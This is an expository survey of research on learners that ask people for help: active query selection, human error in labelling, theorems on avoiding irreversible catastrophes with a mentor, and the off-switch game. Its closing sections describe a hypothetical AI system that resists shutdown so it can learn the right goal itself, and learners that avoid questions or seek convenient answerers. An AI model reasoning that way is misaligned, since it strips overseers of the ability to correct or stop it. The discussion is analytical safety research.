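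A language model can train on mathematics problems by attempting each one several times and reinforcing the attempts that reach the correct answer. If nobody has supplied that answer, an easy substitute is the model's most common answer. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that this works at first and then fails, because the model reinforces its own mistakes until its performance collapses. They therefore let the model request the correct answer for 20% of the problems.

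A correction can be worth more on one problem than on another even when the votes split the same way. Suppose five of eight attempts give the answer 12 and three give 15. If the right answer is 15, training on the vote would reinforce the five wrong attempts and discourage the three right ones, and a correction reverses both effects. If the right answer is 20, every attempt was wrong, and a correction only cancels the effect of training on the vote. By Wang and colleagues' measure, the correction is worth twice as much when the answer is 15. Their method, CARE, trains two small networks to predict such differences before the learner asks for help. The learner keeps the majority answers that look most reliable, requests correct answers where it expects a correction to matter most, and discards the remaining problems.

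The largest of three related models averaged 36.5% on six mathematics tests with no correct answers to learn from and 44.6% with all of them. It averaged 35.5% with correct answers for a random 20% of problems, 36.9% with answers for the 20% with the most divided votes, and 43.6% with CARE, which also used 20% of the answers. Across the three models, CARE achieved between 55% and 88% of the benefit of having all the answers. Selecting by uncertainty alone was again not clearly better than random selection, since it did slightly worse on the two smaller models.

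However, the random learner was at a disadvantage because it kept training on wrong majority answers to the other problems, many of which CARE discarded. When Wang and colleagues let the rival methods train only on problems with correct answers, all of them improved, and CARE beat most but not all of them. Some of CARE's advantage therefore comes from choosing which problems to leave out of training, which a learner could do without asking better questions.

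Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a crowd of unreliable trainers. Four programs judged whether the learner's actions were right, and were correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The learner estimated each trainer's reliability and weighted its verdicts by that estimate. Even a trainer that is right only 30% of the time is useful once the learner knows this, because the learner can reverse its verdicts. The learner asked about the actions it was least sure about, and a second learner asked about random actions for comparison.

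In a simulation of insulin treatment, three artificial patients spent 54%, 76% and 89% of the time in the healthy range for blood sugar when the learner chose its questions by uncertainty. The figures were 50%, 70% and 80% with random questions, and 37%, 46% and 61% with no feedback. Random questions thus supplied roughly 70% to 80% of the improvement. The two methods tied in a taxi game with many good routes, but the advantage of asking by uncertainty grew in mazes that forced the learner through narrow gates. Erskine and colleagues suggest that when many actions are acceptable, being unsure which is best hardly matters. Their trainers made mistakes equally often on easy and hard questions, so asking the hard ones did not lead to more mistakes.

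### What saved effort in 2017

Results were also mixed in the work that established preference comparisons for modern systems. Christiano and colleagues needed human judgments on less than 1% of the learner's behaviour, mainly because the reward model rated the rest. Their method of choosing clips for people to compare was not essential to that saving, since it did worse than random selection on some tasks. They called the method a crude approximation and suggested choosing questions by the expected value of the information instead.

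Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs of a task. Christiano and colleagues cut the time per answer by more than 90% by showing clips of one to two seconds instead, and they collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times as many hours. Most of the games and robot tasks needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of a person's time, and teaching a simulated robot a backflip took about an hour.

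They also found that people's answers were more useful when collected throughout training. This improved the learner's performance and stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. If people judge only early behaviour, the reward model has no examples of what the learner does later, and the learner can drift towards behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. New questions about recent behaviour give people a chance to notice this. The clips can be chosen at random, because a random sample of recent behaviour would also show a trick that the learner used often.

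### The blur between a 5 and a 7

Around 1990, Baum and Lang tested learning from queries on artificial problems in which one neural network had to imitate another, which could classify any input, however strange. On the larger problems, ordinary training stalled after 150 hours of computing with only 90% of the training examples right, and Baum and Lang proposed queries as the alternative. They then tried the method on handwritten digits, with people answering the queries.

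This was the handwriting recogniser that asked people to label hybrid images. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe a typical query as a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7. People answered such queries very inconsistently, and the attempt failed. In principle, the blur is an excellent query because it lies where the remaining hypotheses disagree, as the filter's first post did at severity 512. But psychologists have found that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where one category ends and another begins, and a learner that halves its range will ask about cases near that boundary.

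Real examples can cause the same trouble as invented ones. Suppose the moderator's judgment is no better than a coin toss for posts within 20 points of her cut-off at 700. Six of the ten posts in the filter's search had scores that close (704, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699), so most of her effort would go into answers that carry no information. On a single scale the error is small, because the filter still finishes within about 20 points of 700. With many features, unreliable answers near one part of a boundary can make the learner's rule less accurate elsewhere.

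Angluin and colleagues studied learners that accept "I don't know" as an answer. In one version, the finished rule may classify those cases either way, on the reasoning that if a person cannot tell what a blur is, it does not matter what the learner calls it. This makes sense for meaningless images but less sense for a borderline post, whose author will care whether the filter removes it even if the moderator cannot decide.

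### Questions that are easy to answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a way for a robot to take the person's difficulty into account. Their robot shows two movements and asks which the person prefers. Let q be the answer to question Q, and let ω stand for what the person wants. The information gain is

I = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | ω, Q)],

where H is uncertainty in bits and E is an average over everything the person might want. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty when they answer. The formula used earlier for the filter is the first term alone, which is enough when the answerer is never in doubt.

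Suppose a robot that clears plates gives even odds to its owner wanting slow or fast movements. It could offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. An owner who likes slow movements might pick 4.9 on 52% of occasions, and one who likes fast movements on 48%. The robot has no idea which answer to expect, so the first term is 1 bit. But the owner can barely tell the options apart, so the second term is 0.999 bits, and the gain is about 0.001. If the robot offers 2 and 8 metres per second instead, the owner might pick the option that suits them 95% of the time. The first term is still 1 bit, the second falls to 0.29, and the gain is 0.71 bits, about 600 times as much. (The speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 are an example from the paper, while the percentages are invented.)

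Robots at the time often used a different rule, *volume removal*, which picks the question expected to remove the most weight from the hypotheses. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options is optimal under this rule. Every hypothesis gives each answer a probability of 50%, so either answer halves the weight of every hypothesis. This removes half of the total weight, the most the rule can achieve, but the hypotheses' relative weights stay the same, so the robot learns nothing. The rule had worked in practice only because programs searching for its best question usually settled on a different one.

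The robot also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, which can represent the time it takes or how hard it is to interpret. The robot asks the question whose expected gain exceeds its penalty by the most, and stops when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. If the penalty were 0.2 bits per question, the robot would ask a question worth 0.71 bits but stop once the best remaining question was worth 0.15. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is the best time to stop, because the expected gain from a question can only shrink as the robot learns from the answers to other questions.

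A rule like this could have saved the teachers some of the time they spent after Simon had learned the concept. But someone has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth. The robot also calculates the gain from its own beliefs, so it will stop early if it is confident and wrong.

In four simulated tasks, each with 100 artificial users, robots learned faster when they chose questions by information gain than by volume removal. The users also gave fewer wrong answers, especially near the start. Letting them answer "about equal" reduced wrong answers further. Random questions led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did, a smaller gap than for volume removal.

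Bıyık and colleagues then recruited 15 people to teach a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 to teach a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They were more often unable to tell the two options apart in the volume-removal questions, and this difference was significant in both simulations. After the simulations, they watched the behaviour learned with each method and preferred the information-gain version (p < 0.05). Both methods had asked the same number of questions, so the robots had apparently learned more per answer from the easier ones.

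The study with people did not include random questions, so it shows that information gain beats a flawed alternative, but not how much effort people save overall when the learner chooses its questions. It also measured how easy the questions felt, not how long people took to answer them. A question that is easy to answer can still give a false impression of the learner. Habibian and colleagues also used information gain to choose their purely informative questions, and people found those questions poor at showing what the robot had learned.

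### Crowded screens, long sessions and disagreement

Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023), in *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, compared people with a program that always answers correctly. Eighteen volunteers labelled pictures of cats and dogs, which appeared one, three, six or nine at a time and changed every four seconds. After a few labels, the learner began to mark its own guess on each picture. A guess the volunteer did not change counted as their answer. Volunteers saw every picture in some rounds, and in others only those for which the learner's guess was uncertain, on average 62% of the pictures.

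When the screen showed one or three pictures, people labelled them accurately, and the learner did about as well with their answers as with perfect ones. People were less accurate with six pictures and even less accurate with nine, where the learner did clearly worse with their answers than with perfect ones. Hiding the pictures the learner was sure about made little difference when there were few on the screen but helped when there were many. When people have more to look at than they can manage, active learning can therefore improve the quality of their answers as well as reduce the number needed.

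The experiment does not establish the cause of this improvement. Hiding pictures at random would also have made the screen less crowded, but Tegen and colleagues did not test that. Volunteers also saw the full set before the reduced set at each level, so practice may have helped. The learner chose what to hide better than chance, since it guessed wrong on 15% of the hidden pictures and 36% of those it showed, but the volunteers could not correct the hidden errors. The learner also treated silence as agreement, so it could not distinguish a volunteer who ran out of time from one who approved of every guess, and it then trained on its own mistakes.

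These results concern strain at a single moment. Fatigue builds up over hours and is harder to assess from such studies. The picture session lasted 20 to 25 minutes, and the robot study asked each person 30 questions per task. The contractors who judged clips for Christiano and colleagues gave up to five hours of answers per task, but their average response time does not show whether they slowed down or grew careless towards the end.

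*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists several related problems as open. One is whether it helps to give people more time to judge a model's work, given that they then make fewer judgments. In theory, people should decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard, because extra thought changes little in either case, but it isn't clear that they do this when judging AI systems. Another problem is that auditors find it hard to stay alert for rare failures when nearly all the work they see is faultless. Random audit questions carry this risk because most concern cases the learner gets right, whereas a learner that asks only about borderline cases gives people hard questions without a break.

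People also disagree with one another. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and variable between annotators, which is one reason a committee of reward models may disagree about a pair of responses. If people split six to four between two responses, more answers will measure the split more precisely but will not remove it. A learner that asks wherever its predictions are uncertain may keep returning to such pairs.

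Repeating a question helps only with some mistakes. If each of three people is wrong 20% of the time, independently, their majority answer is wrong 10.4% of the time, so tripling the effort roughly halves the error rate. If the mistake comes from a bias that all three share, the majority answer will be wrong too. Angluin and colleagues make a similar distinction between errors that change when the learner asks again and errors that persist. AISI's research agenda includes weighting answers by people's confidence, pooling them and letting people discuss a case first, but AISI considers it an open question whether these would improve the training of AI systems.

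### How much of a saving survives

Simulated answerers do not tire, misread a question or change their minds unless a researcher programs them to. When researchers add mistakes, as Erskine and colleagues did, they may spread them evenly over all questions. People's mistakes cluster where two options are nearly equal or a case lies close to a boundary, and many learners select those cases to ask about. Language models add a further difficulty if training on people's judgments makes the models' errors harder to spot. A study with simulated answerers can therefore accurately measure how many correct answers a learner needs but still overestimate how much work the learner will save people.

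On some tasks, however, Christiano and colleagues found that learners trained on people's judgments did better than learners trained on the task's true score. They suggest that people may guide a learner better along the way, for instance by preferring a clip that shows progress before any points have been scored, which a program that compares clips only by score cannot do.

An example with invented numbers shows how harder questions can reduce the saving from choosing which questions to ask. Suppose a learner needs 6,000 answers to random questions. Each takes a person four seconds and is wrong 5% of the time, so the work takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. With chosen questions, the learner needs only 1,000 answers if people answer just as quickly and accurately. A yes/no answer that is wrong with probability e carries at most 1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) is the filter's formula for information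 gain with e in place of p. This limit is 0.71 bits when e is 5%, 0.39 at 15% and 0.19 at 25%, so the learner has to ask more questions to get the same information from less reliable answers.

| Chosen questions | Answers needed | Human time | Saving over random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds each, 5% wrong | 1,000 | 1 h 7 min | 6 times |
| 6 seconds each, 5% wrong | 1,000 | 1 h 40 min | 4 times |
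| 6 seconds each, 15% wrong | 1,830 | 3 h 3 min | 2.2 times |
| 6 seconds each, 25% wrong | 3,780 | 6 h 18 min | 1.1 times |

In the last row, the learner still asks about a third fewer questions, but people save only 22 minutes. Even that saving is optimistic, because it assumes that the learner has people's true error rates and uses every answer perfectly. A learner that gave equal weight to all the answers could do worse than one that chose its questions at random.

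Chosen questions can also be easier than random ones. If they took three seconds each and people were wrong only 2% of the time, the learner would need about 830 answers, and people would finish in 42 minutes, nearly ten times faster than with random questions. Melikidze and colleagues got their best results from pairs with a large gap in quality, which might be easy questions, since people can usually tell a good response from a bad one. Their judge was a language model, so the experiment does not show how long people would take to judge those pairs or how often they would be wrong.

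## Mathematical results on asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

A learner that has to ask before it acts, because some mistakes cannot be undone, must first recognise when it needs to ask.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell. A learner has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It has no evidence about which is which and can find out only by trying one, after which the choice is permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes the same point with two worlds that differ only in which action is the trap. Without further information, any learner does badly in at least one of them.

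Most theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some results hold only if every mistake can be undone, and others assume the learner returns to its starting point after each attempt. A third approach scores the learner only on what it does from its current position, so a learner that has done permanent damage still counts as successful if none of its remaining options would be any better. Kosoy points out that learners designed for such settings explore at random and eventually fall into every trap they encounter.

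Small risks also add up. A learner that is 99.9% safe at each step has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing 1,000 steps safely. To reach 95%, it would have to cut the risk per step from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. Learning theorists usually aim for a low average error rate, but when mistakes cannot be undone, the risk over the whole run has to be low.

### Acting only when certain

The strictest solution is never to act on a guess. In *Knows What It Knows* (2008), Li, Littman and Walsh study a learner that receives cases in an order it does not control. For each case, the learner either gives an answer or says "I don't know" and is then told the answer. The whole run counts as a failure if any answer the learner gives is wrong.

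If the list of hypotheses is finite, the learner can keep track of those that fit everything it has seen, called the version space, and answer only when they all agree. Each time it says "I don't know", the outcome it then sees rules out at least one hypothesis. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. With 20 regulars there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 379 times. Memorising the outcome for every possible group could take more than a million evenings.

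Requiring a learner to be certain before it predicts can greatly increase how often it needs help. Suppose a moderator removes posts with a particular combination of 20 yes/no features. If the combination specifies all 20, only one of 1,048,576 kinds of post matches it, and each "keep" rules out only one possibility. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) explains that a learner that must be certain may have to see all but one of these kinds before it can predict the last. A learner allowed to make mistakes can guess "keep" whenever it is unsure, and Li and colleagues note that it will be wrong at most 21 times.

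### A mentor and a measure of similarity

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) allow mistakes as long as their combined risk is small. At each of T steps, the learner sees an input x, a list of n numbers that describes its situation, and then either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff μ of an action is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding one over the whole run.

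Regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as T grows. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

To act without asking, the learner has to apply what the mentor did in one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalisation*. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′

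|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number. In other words, an action that the mentor chose in a similar situation is nearly as safe as the one they would choose now. If L is 0.1 and the situations are 0.01 apart, borrowing the action adds a risk of at most 1 in 1,000.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the situation would have to represent the two spots as very different. Without some assumption that situations described as similar carry similar risks, a single departure from the mentor's action could be fatal. The learner would then have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible in general for a learner that rarely asks for help.

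### Why a learner may have to keep asking

Their first theorem shows that, even with local generalisation, any learner whose share of questions falls to zero has regret approaching 1, the maximum, on some problems. On these problems, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof places all situations on a line and divides it into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next. With f sections, the risky action's probability of failure peaks at L/(2f) in the middle of each section and falls to zero at the edges.

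Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get an answer, so the learner has to guess in those, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 risky actions, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, and its chance of surviving is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. With a million sections, each wrong action would carry so little risk that the learner would have at least a 61% chance of surviving even if it always guessed wrong. This is why the proof uses many more sections than questions, but many fewer sections than steps.

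### Acting in familiar situations and asking in unfamiliar ones

These problems require a mentor whose behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, which the positive theorem rules out. The theorem assumes that the learner knows a class of policies with finite VC dimension that includes the mentor's policy, and that the inputs are not heavily concentrated in a small part of the space. The assumption about inputs is unnecessary if the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the cases one at a time can force on the best possible learner. Even cut-offs on a continuous scale have an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can always pick a case in the range where the cut-off could still lie.

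The learner begins by reducing the class to a finite list of candidate policies with equal weights. At each step, it asks the mentor with a small, fixed probability, regardless of the situation. When it does, it lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently from the mentor. On the other steps, it draws a candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and compares the current situation with stored ones in which the mentor took the action this candidate proposes. If one of them is close enough, the learner takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, takes the action the mentor shows and stores the new example.

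The random questions limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the comparison limits how much risk each one adds. When the learner departs from the mentor's policy in a familiar situation, it takes an action that the mentor took in a nearby situation, so the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two. The random questions also check situations that seem familiar. A stricter threshold for "close enough" reduces the risk from each mistake but leads to more questions. If the designer sets the threshold correctly for the length of the run, both the total added risk and the frequency of questions approach zero as runs get longer.

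For shorter runs the guarantee is weak. The bound on added risk is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T, where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe the situation. If every constant is 1, a million steps give a bound of 0.14 for n = 1 and 0.87 for n = 2. For n = 3 the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the probability of a catastrophe.

### Earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe

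A surgical robot also has to do its job, so the 2025 paper extends the result to learners that must earn reward in a world where actions can permanently change which situations come next. Regret is now the difference in reward between two separate runs from the same start, one by the mentor and one by the learner. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the gap between their rewards at every later step adds to the learner's regret.

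The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. It starts with a learner that is told the correct action after every step, in a world without catastrophes. The first reduction makes this learner ask on a random subset of the T steps, k on average, and learn only from those answers. Its expected number of mistakes is then at most T/k times the original learner's bound for k steps. For example, if the original makes at most 20 mistakes in k steps, a version that asks on one step in ten makes at most 200 on average over all T steps.

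The second reduction adds the comparison with stored situations, which produces a learner that avoids catastrophe. The third leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that if the learner's total added risk is at most R in every problem of the catastrophe kind, it loses at most (T + 1) × R in reward. The proof can treat the chance of moving into any given set of situations as a payoff, so a learner that does well for all such payoffs must reach each set with nearly the same probability as the mentor.

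The final bound on both the total reward lost and the number of questions is proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from a logarithm. Because the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, each percentage in the table describes both the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the learner asks. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers that describe a situation (n) | Exponent | Share of a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
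|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 11/12 | 32% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The guarantee weakens because the learner needs stored examples near every situation it may meet. Ten evenly spaced examples cover a line at intervals of a tenth, but a square needs 100 and a space with n dimensions needs 10ⁿ. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier bound for worlds in which every mistake is recoverable has the same exponent, so the weakness seems to come more from the number of dimensions than from the danger of permanent mistakes. They suggest giving the learner recorded data at the start so that the mentor does not have to cover the whole space by answering questions. They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

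### Reasoning about possible worlds

Two earlier approaches use probabilities instead of distances. The learner keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a learner that plans for the worst and can ask a mentor for help. It collects hypotheses about the world, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%, then picks the plan whose worst result under any of them is best. To decide whether to ask, it samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor. It asks for help when these imply that the mentor would do better than the plan's worst result by more than a random margin, or when every plan's worst result is zero. In the long run, the learner does at least as well as the mentor, and its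 probability of asking falls to zero.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, the learner's list of hypotheses includes a "doomed" copy of the true world, which is identical until the event occurs and gives no reward afterwards. No observation before the event can distinguish the two. If β is close enough to 1, the copy stays among the hypotheses the learner plans for, so any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The probability that the learner is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the copy's initial probability. If that initial probability is 1 in 10,000, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% requires a β of at least 0.999999.

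Nobody has to describe the event in advance, or even recognise it when it happens, so the theorem covers both disasters and improvements that the designers never thought of. The learner will probably avoid anything new unless the mentor does it first, and the mentor acts less and less often. Cohen and Hutter's performance results hold only in the limit, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of hypotheses.

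Kosoy's learner judges which actions are safe by what the mentor might do. The mentor must never enter a trap and must have at least some minimum chance of taking the best action in every state. The learner takes an action only if, under every hypothesis it still holds, the mentor might take that action. Otherwise it lets the mentor decide. A mentor who picked almost at random among safe actions would be enough, and the learner could end up doing much better than the mentor.

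If the learner plans about H steps ahead, its total loss compared with the best possible policy grows at most as H^(3/4), and the number of decisions it hands over grows at most as H^(1/4). For a million steps, these factors are about 32,000 and 32. Both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, so having 100 hypotheses multiplies them by 1,000. The bound on the loss is then about 32 million, which is more than the learner could lose in a million steps. Kosoy assumes a finite number of states, so that the learner can eventually see what the mentor does in each one, but Plaut and colleagues object that real situations never repeat exactly.

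### Mistakes the learner inherits

These guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. Both papers by Plaut and colleagues measure the learner against its mentor, so a learner that matches a mentor who is 99.9% safe per step has zero regret but still has a 63% chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to build the system. Kosoy's learner can improve on a mediocre mentor but not on one who enters traps. In Cohen and Hutter's model, once a mentor has caused a disaster, the learner no longer has a reason to avoid causing it again.

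In all of these models, the mentor chooses the action instead of approving the learner's choice. Cohen and Hutter's reason is that a person may not recognise that a complicated series of actions will end in disaster, even if they would never have stumbled into it themselves. All the models also assume that the mentor's policy does not change, however tired the mentor is, and that the learner cannot influence it.

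### Recognising the unfamiliar

The theorems of Plaut and colleagues also require perfect measurements of distance. If the moderator's filter compared posts only by severity, a Portuguese post would look familiar as soon as the filter had stored an English one with a similar score, and the filter would act without asking. Local generalisation would fail here because the comparison leaves out language, which matters to the decision.

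Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, tested how well trained agents recognise when they need help. The agents had mastered simple versions of mazes, video games and robot tasks. They then faced unfamiliar versions, where they could ask an expert program for help but incurred a penalty for doing so. One method learned which situations resembled those in training and asked for help in the rest. Simpler methods, which asked when the agent had low confidence in its next action, did significantly better than this one in 10 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a well-chosen rate, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and no method performed best in more than three environments.

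These results suggest that reliable measures of familiarity are still hard to build. They do not suggest that asking at random is safe, because the score was average reward minus a penalty for asking for help. An agent that asks at random can score well and still act without help at the one moment when a mistake would be fatal.

Language models can also be told to stop when they are unsure. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks that involved simulated tools, such as bank accounts and door locks, and instructions that left out something important. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

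The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score more than doubled, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe. The researchers chose tasks where continuing was often dangerous, so the results do not show how often these models would stop needlessly in ordinary work. The models also learned nothing from stopping, so they would stop just as often next time.

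*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot on 134 simulated trips through tunnels in which people could step in when it got stuck. Its training penalises high estimates for actions unlike those in the data, a practical method similar to Cohen and Hutter's pessimism. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a driving agent ask an expert when its uncertainty passes a threshold based on its recent experience, up to a fixed total number of requests. The threshold and the limit keep the number of requests manageable, but neither fits the theorems well. A threshold of this kind can rise during a long stretch of unfamiliar road, and an agent that has used up its requests has to act alone whatever it encounters. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) includes an aircraft task that combines a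 weak expert with catastrophic failure, where matching the mentor offers the least protection.

### When the questions stop

One aim of this research is for the rate of questions to fall, which frees the mentor for other work. In Cohen and Hutter's model, the rate falls over time. The learner that Plaut and colleagues described in 2025 is given the length of the run in advance. It asks its random questions at a constant rate throughout the run, but the rate is lower for longer runs. When a single number is enough to describe the learner's situation, the rate is about 10% of steps in a run of 10,000 steps and 1% in a run of 100 million.

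Fewer questions also give the mentor less information. When the learner stops asking, the mentor cannot tell whether it has learned the mentor's policy or whether its measure of distance leaves out a feature such as language. The theorems' guarantee that silence is a good sign depends on assumptions that the mentor cannot check by waiting for questions.

A designer could keep asking random audit questions for as long as the system runs. In the catastrophe model, these questions don't add to regret, because regret is measured against the mentor's own action. They only take up the mentor's time. Asking at one step in 1,000 would mean 10,000 questions over ten million steps. But the mentor in these models only shows what they would do, without seeing what the learner was about to do. If the interface also displayed the learner's proposed action, the mentor could count how often the two differ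 and notice if the learner was getting worse.

An AI agent can also take the person's place. In *EqC* (2026), a robot learned to fold clothes from 18 demonstrations. When an alarm signaled that the robot was starting to struggle, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took over and finished the task, and the robot then trained on the recovery. The robot could get help without waiting for a person, but people would learn where it had struggled only if someone read the records.

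## Mathematical results on learners that can influence the answers

The mentors in these models act the same way whatever the learner does. A real person's answer can depend on who asks, when they ask, and what the person has just seen. A learner that pursues a reward can therefore have reason to avoid a question, or to ask whoever will give the most convenient answer.

### What an answer is worth

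For such a learner, the value of an answer is the expected improvement in its choice. Suppose the right one of two actions scores 10 and the wrong one scores 0. A learner that is 60% sure which action is right expects to score 6 by acting on its best guess and 10 if it gets a perfect answer first, so the answer is worth 4. The same answer is worth 0.2 to a learner that is 98% sure. If each question subtracts 0.5 for the person's time, only the learner that is 60% sure will ask.

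Unlike information gain, this measure accounts for the stakes. If the right action earned a reward of 1,000, an answer would be worth 20 even to a learner that was 98% sure. But misplaced confidence distorts both measures. A learner that is 98% sure but right only 60% of the time will not ask for an answer that is actually worth 4.

The person's mistakes reduce the value of an answer further. If the person is right 90% of the time, the answer is worth 3 to the learner that is 60% sure. It is worth nothing to the learner that is 98% sure, because that learner would still be 84% sure of its choice after being told it was wrong.

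### A robot with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot's goal is to benefit a person. It is considering an action worth U to that person, but it does not know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

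If the person allows every action with a positive U and stops every action with a negative one, waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}.

Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to U = 10 and 40% to U = −10. The two terms are 6 and 4, so waiting gains 4. If the probabilities are 98% and 2%, waiting gains 0.2. Because Δ is never negative, the robot has no reason to disable the switch. This holds only if the robot treats the person's decision as evidence about U. If it treats a press of the switch as a random event unrelated to U, waiting is never better than acting on its best guess.

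The guarantee also requires a person who makes no mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, the robot that is 60% sure still gains 3 by waiting, but the robot that is 98% sure loses 0.8. A learner can ignore an answer it considers unreliable, so the answer's value cannot fall below zero, but a robot that leaves its switch working has to accept the person's decision, which can do harm by the robot's own calculation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that in some cases a robot should not defer to a person. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot with misplaced confidence would reach the same conclusion about a competent adult.

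For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′(U) is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains by waiting if it is uncertain enough and the person's decisions follow U closely enough. In these calculations the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it doubt everything. Excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

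The off-switch game is a simple *assistance game*, in which a person and a learner share a reward but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this gives the person a reason to teach and the learner a reason to learn, so a designer doesn't have to add either as a separate goal. Such games are hard to solve at scale. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the program AssistanceZero as the first scalable method, and reports that it helped effectively in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

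In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot always has reason to defer if the person knows everything it knows, and never has reason to defer if it knows everything the person knows. When each knows something the other does not, deference is less predictable, and giving the person more information can make the robot defer less.

### When the learner expects to know enough

In the off-switch game, the robot's only evidence about U is the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with access to other evidence might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, develops this into a general objection.

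In its example, an AI system thinks one of three goals is right and that people know which. It starts to pursue the first and sees its programmers approach the off switch, so it infers that one of the other two is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compromise between those two would score 4 whichever is right, while people would score 7 on the right goal if the system shut down. Shutting down is then better than compromising. But the system could instead avoid being switched off, watch people until it knows the right goal, and score 10 by pursuing that goal itself. A system that foresees this has reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain about the goal.

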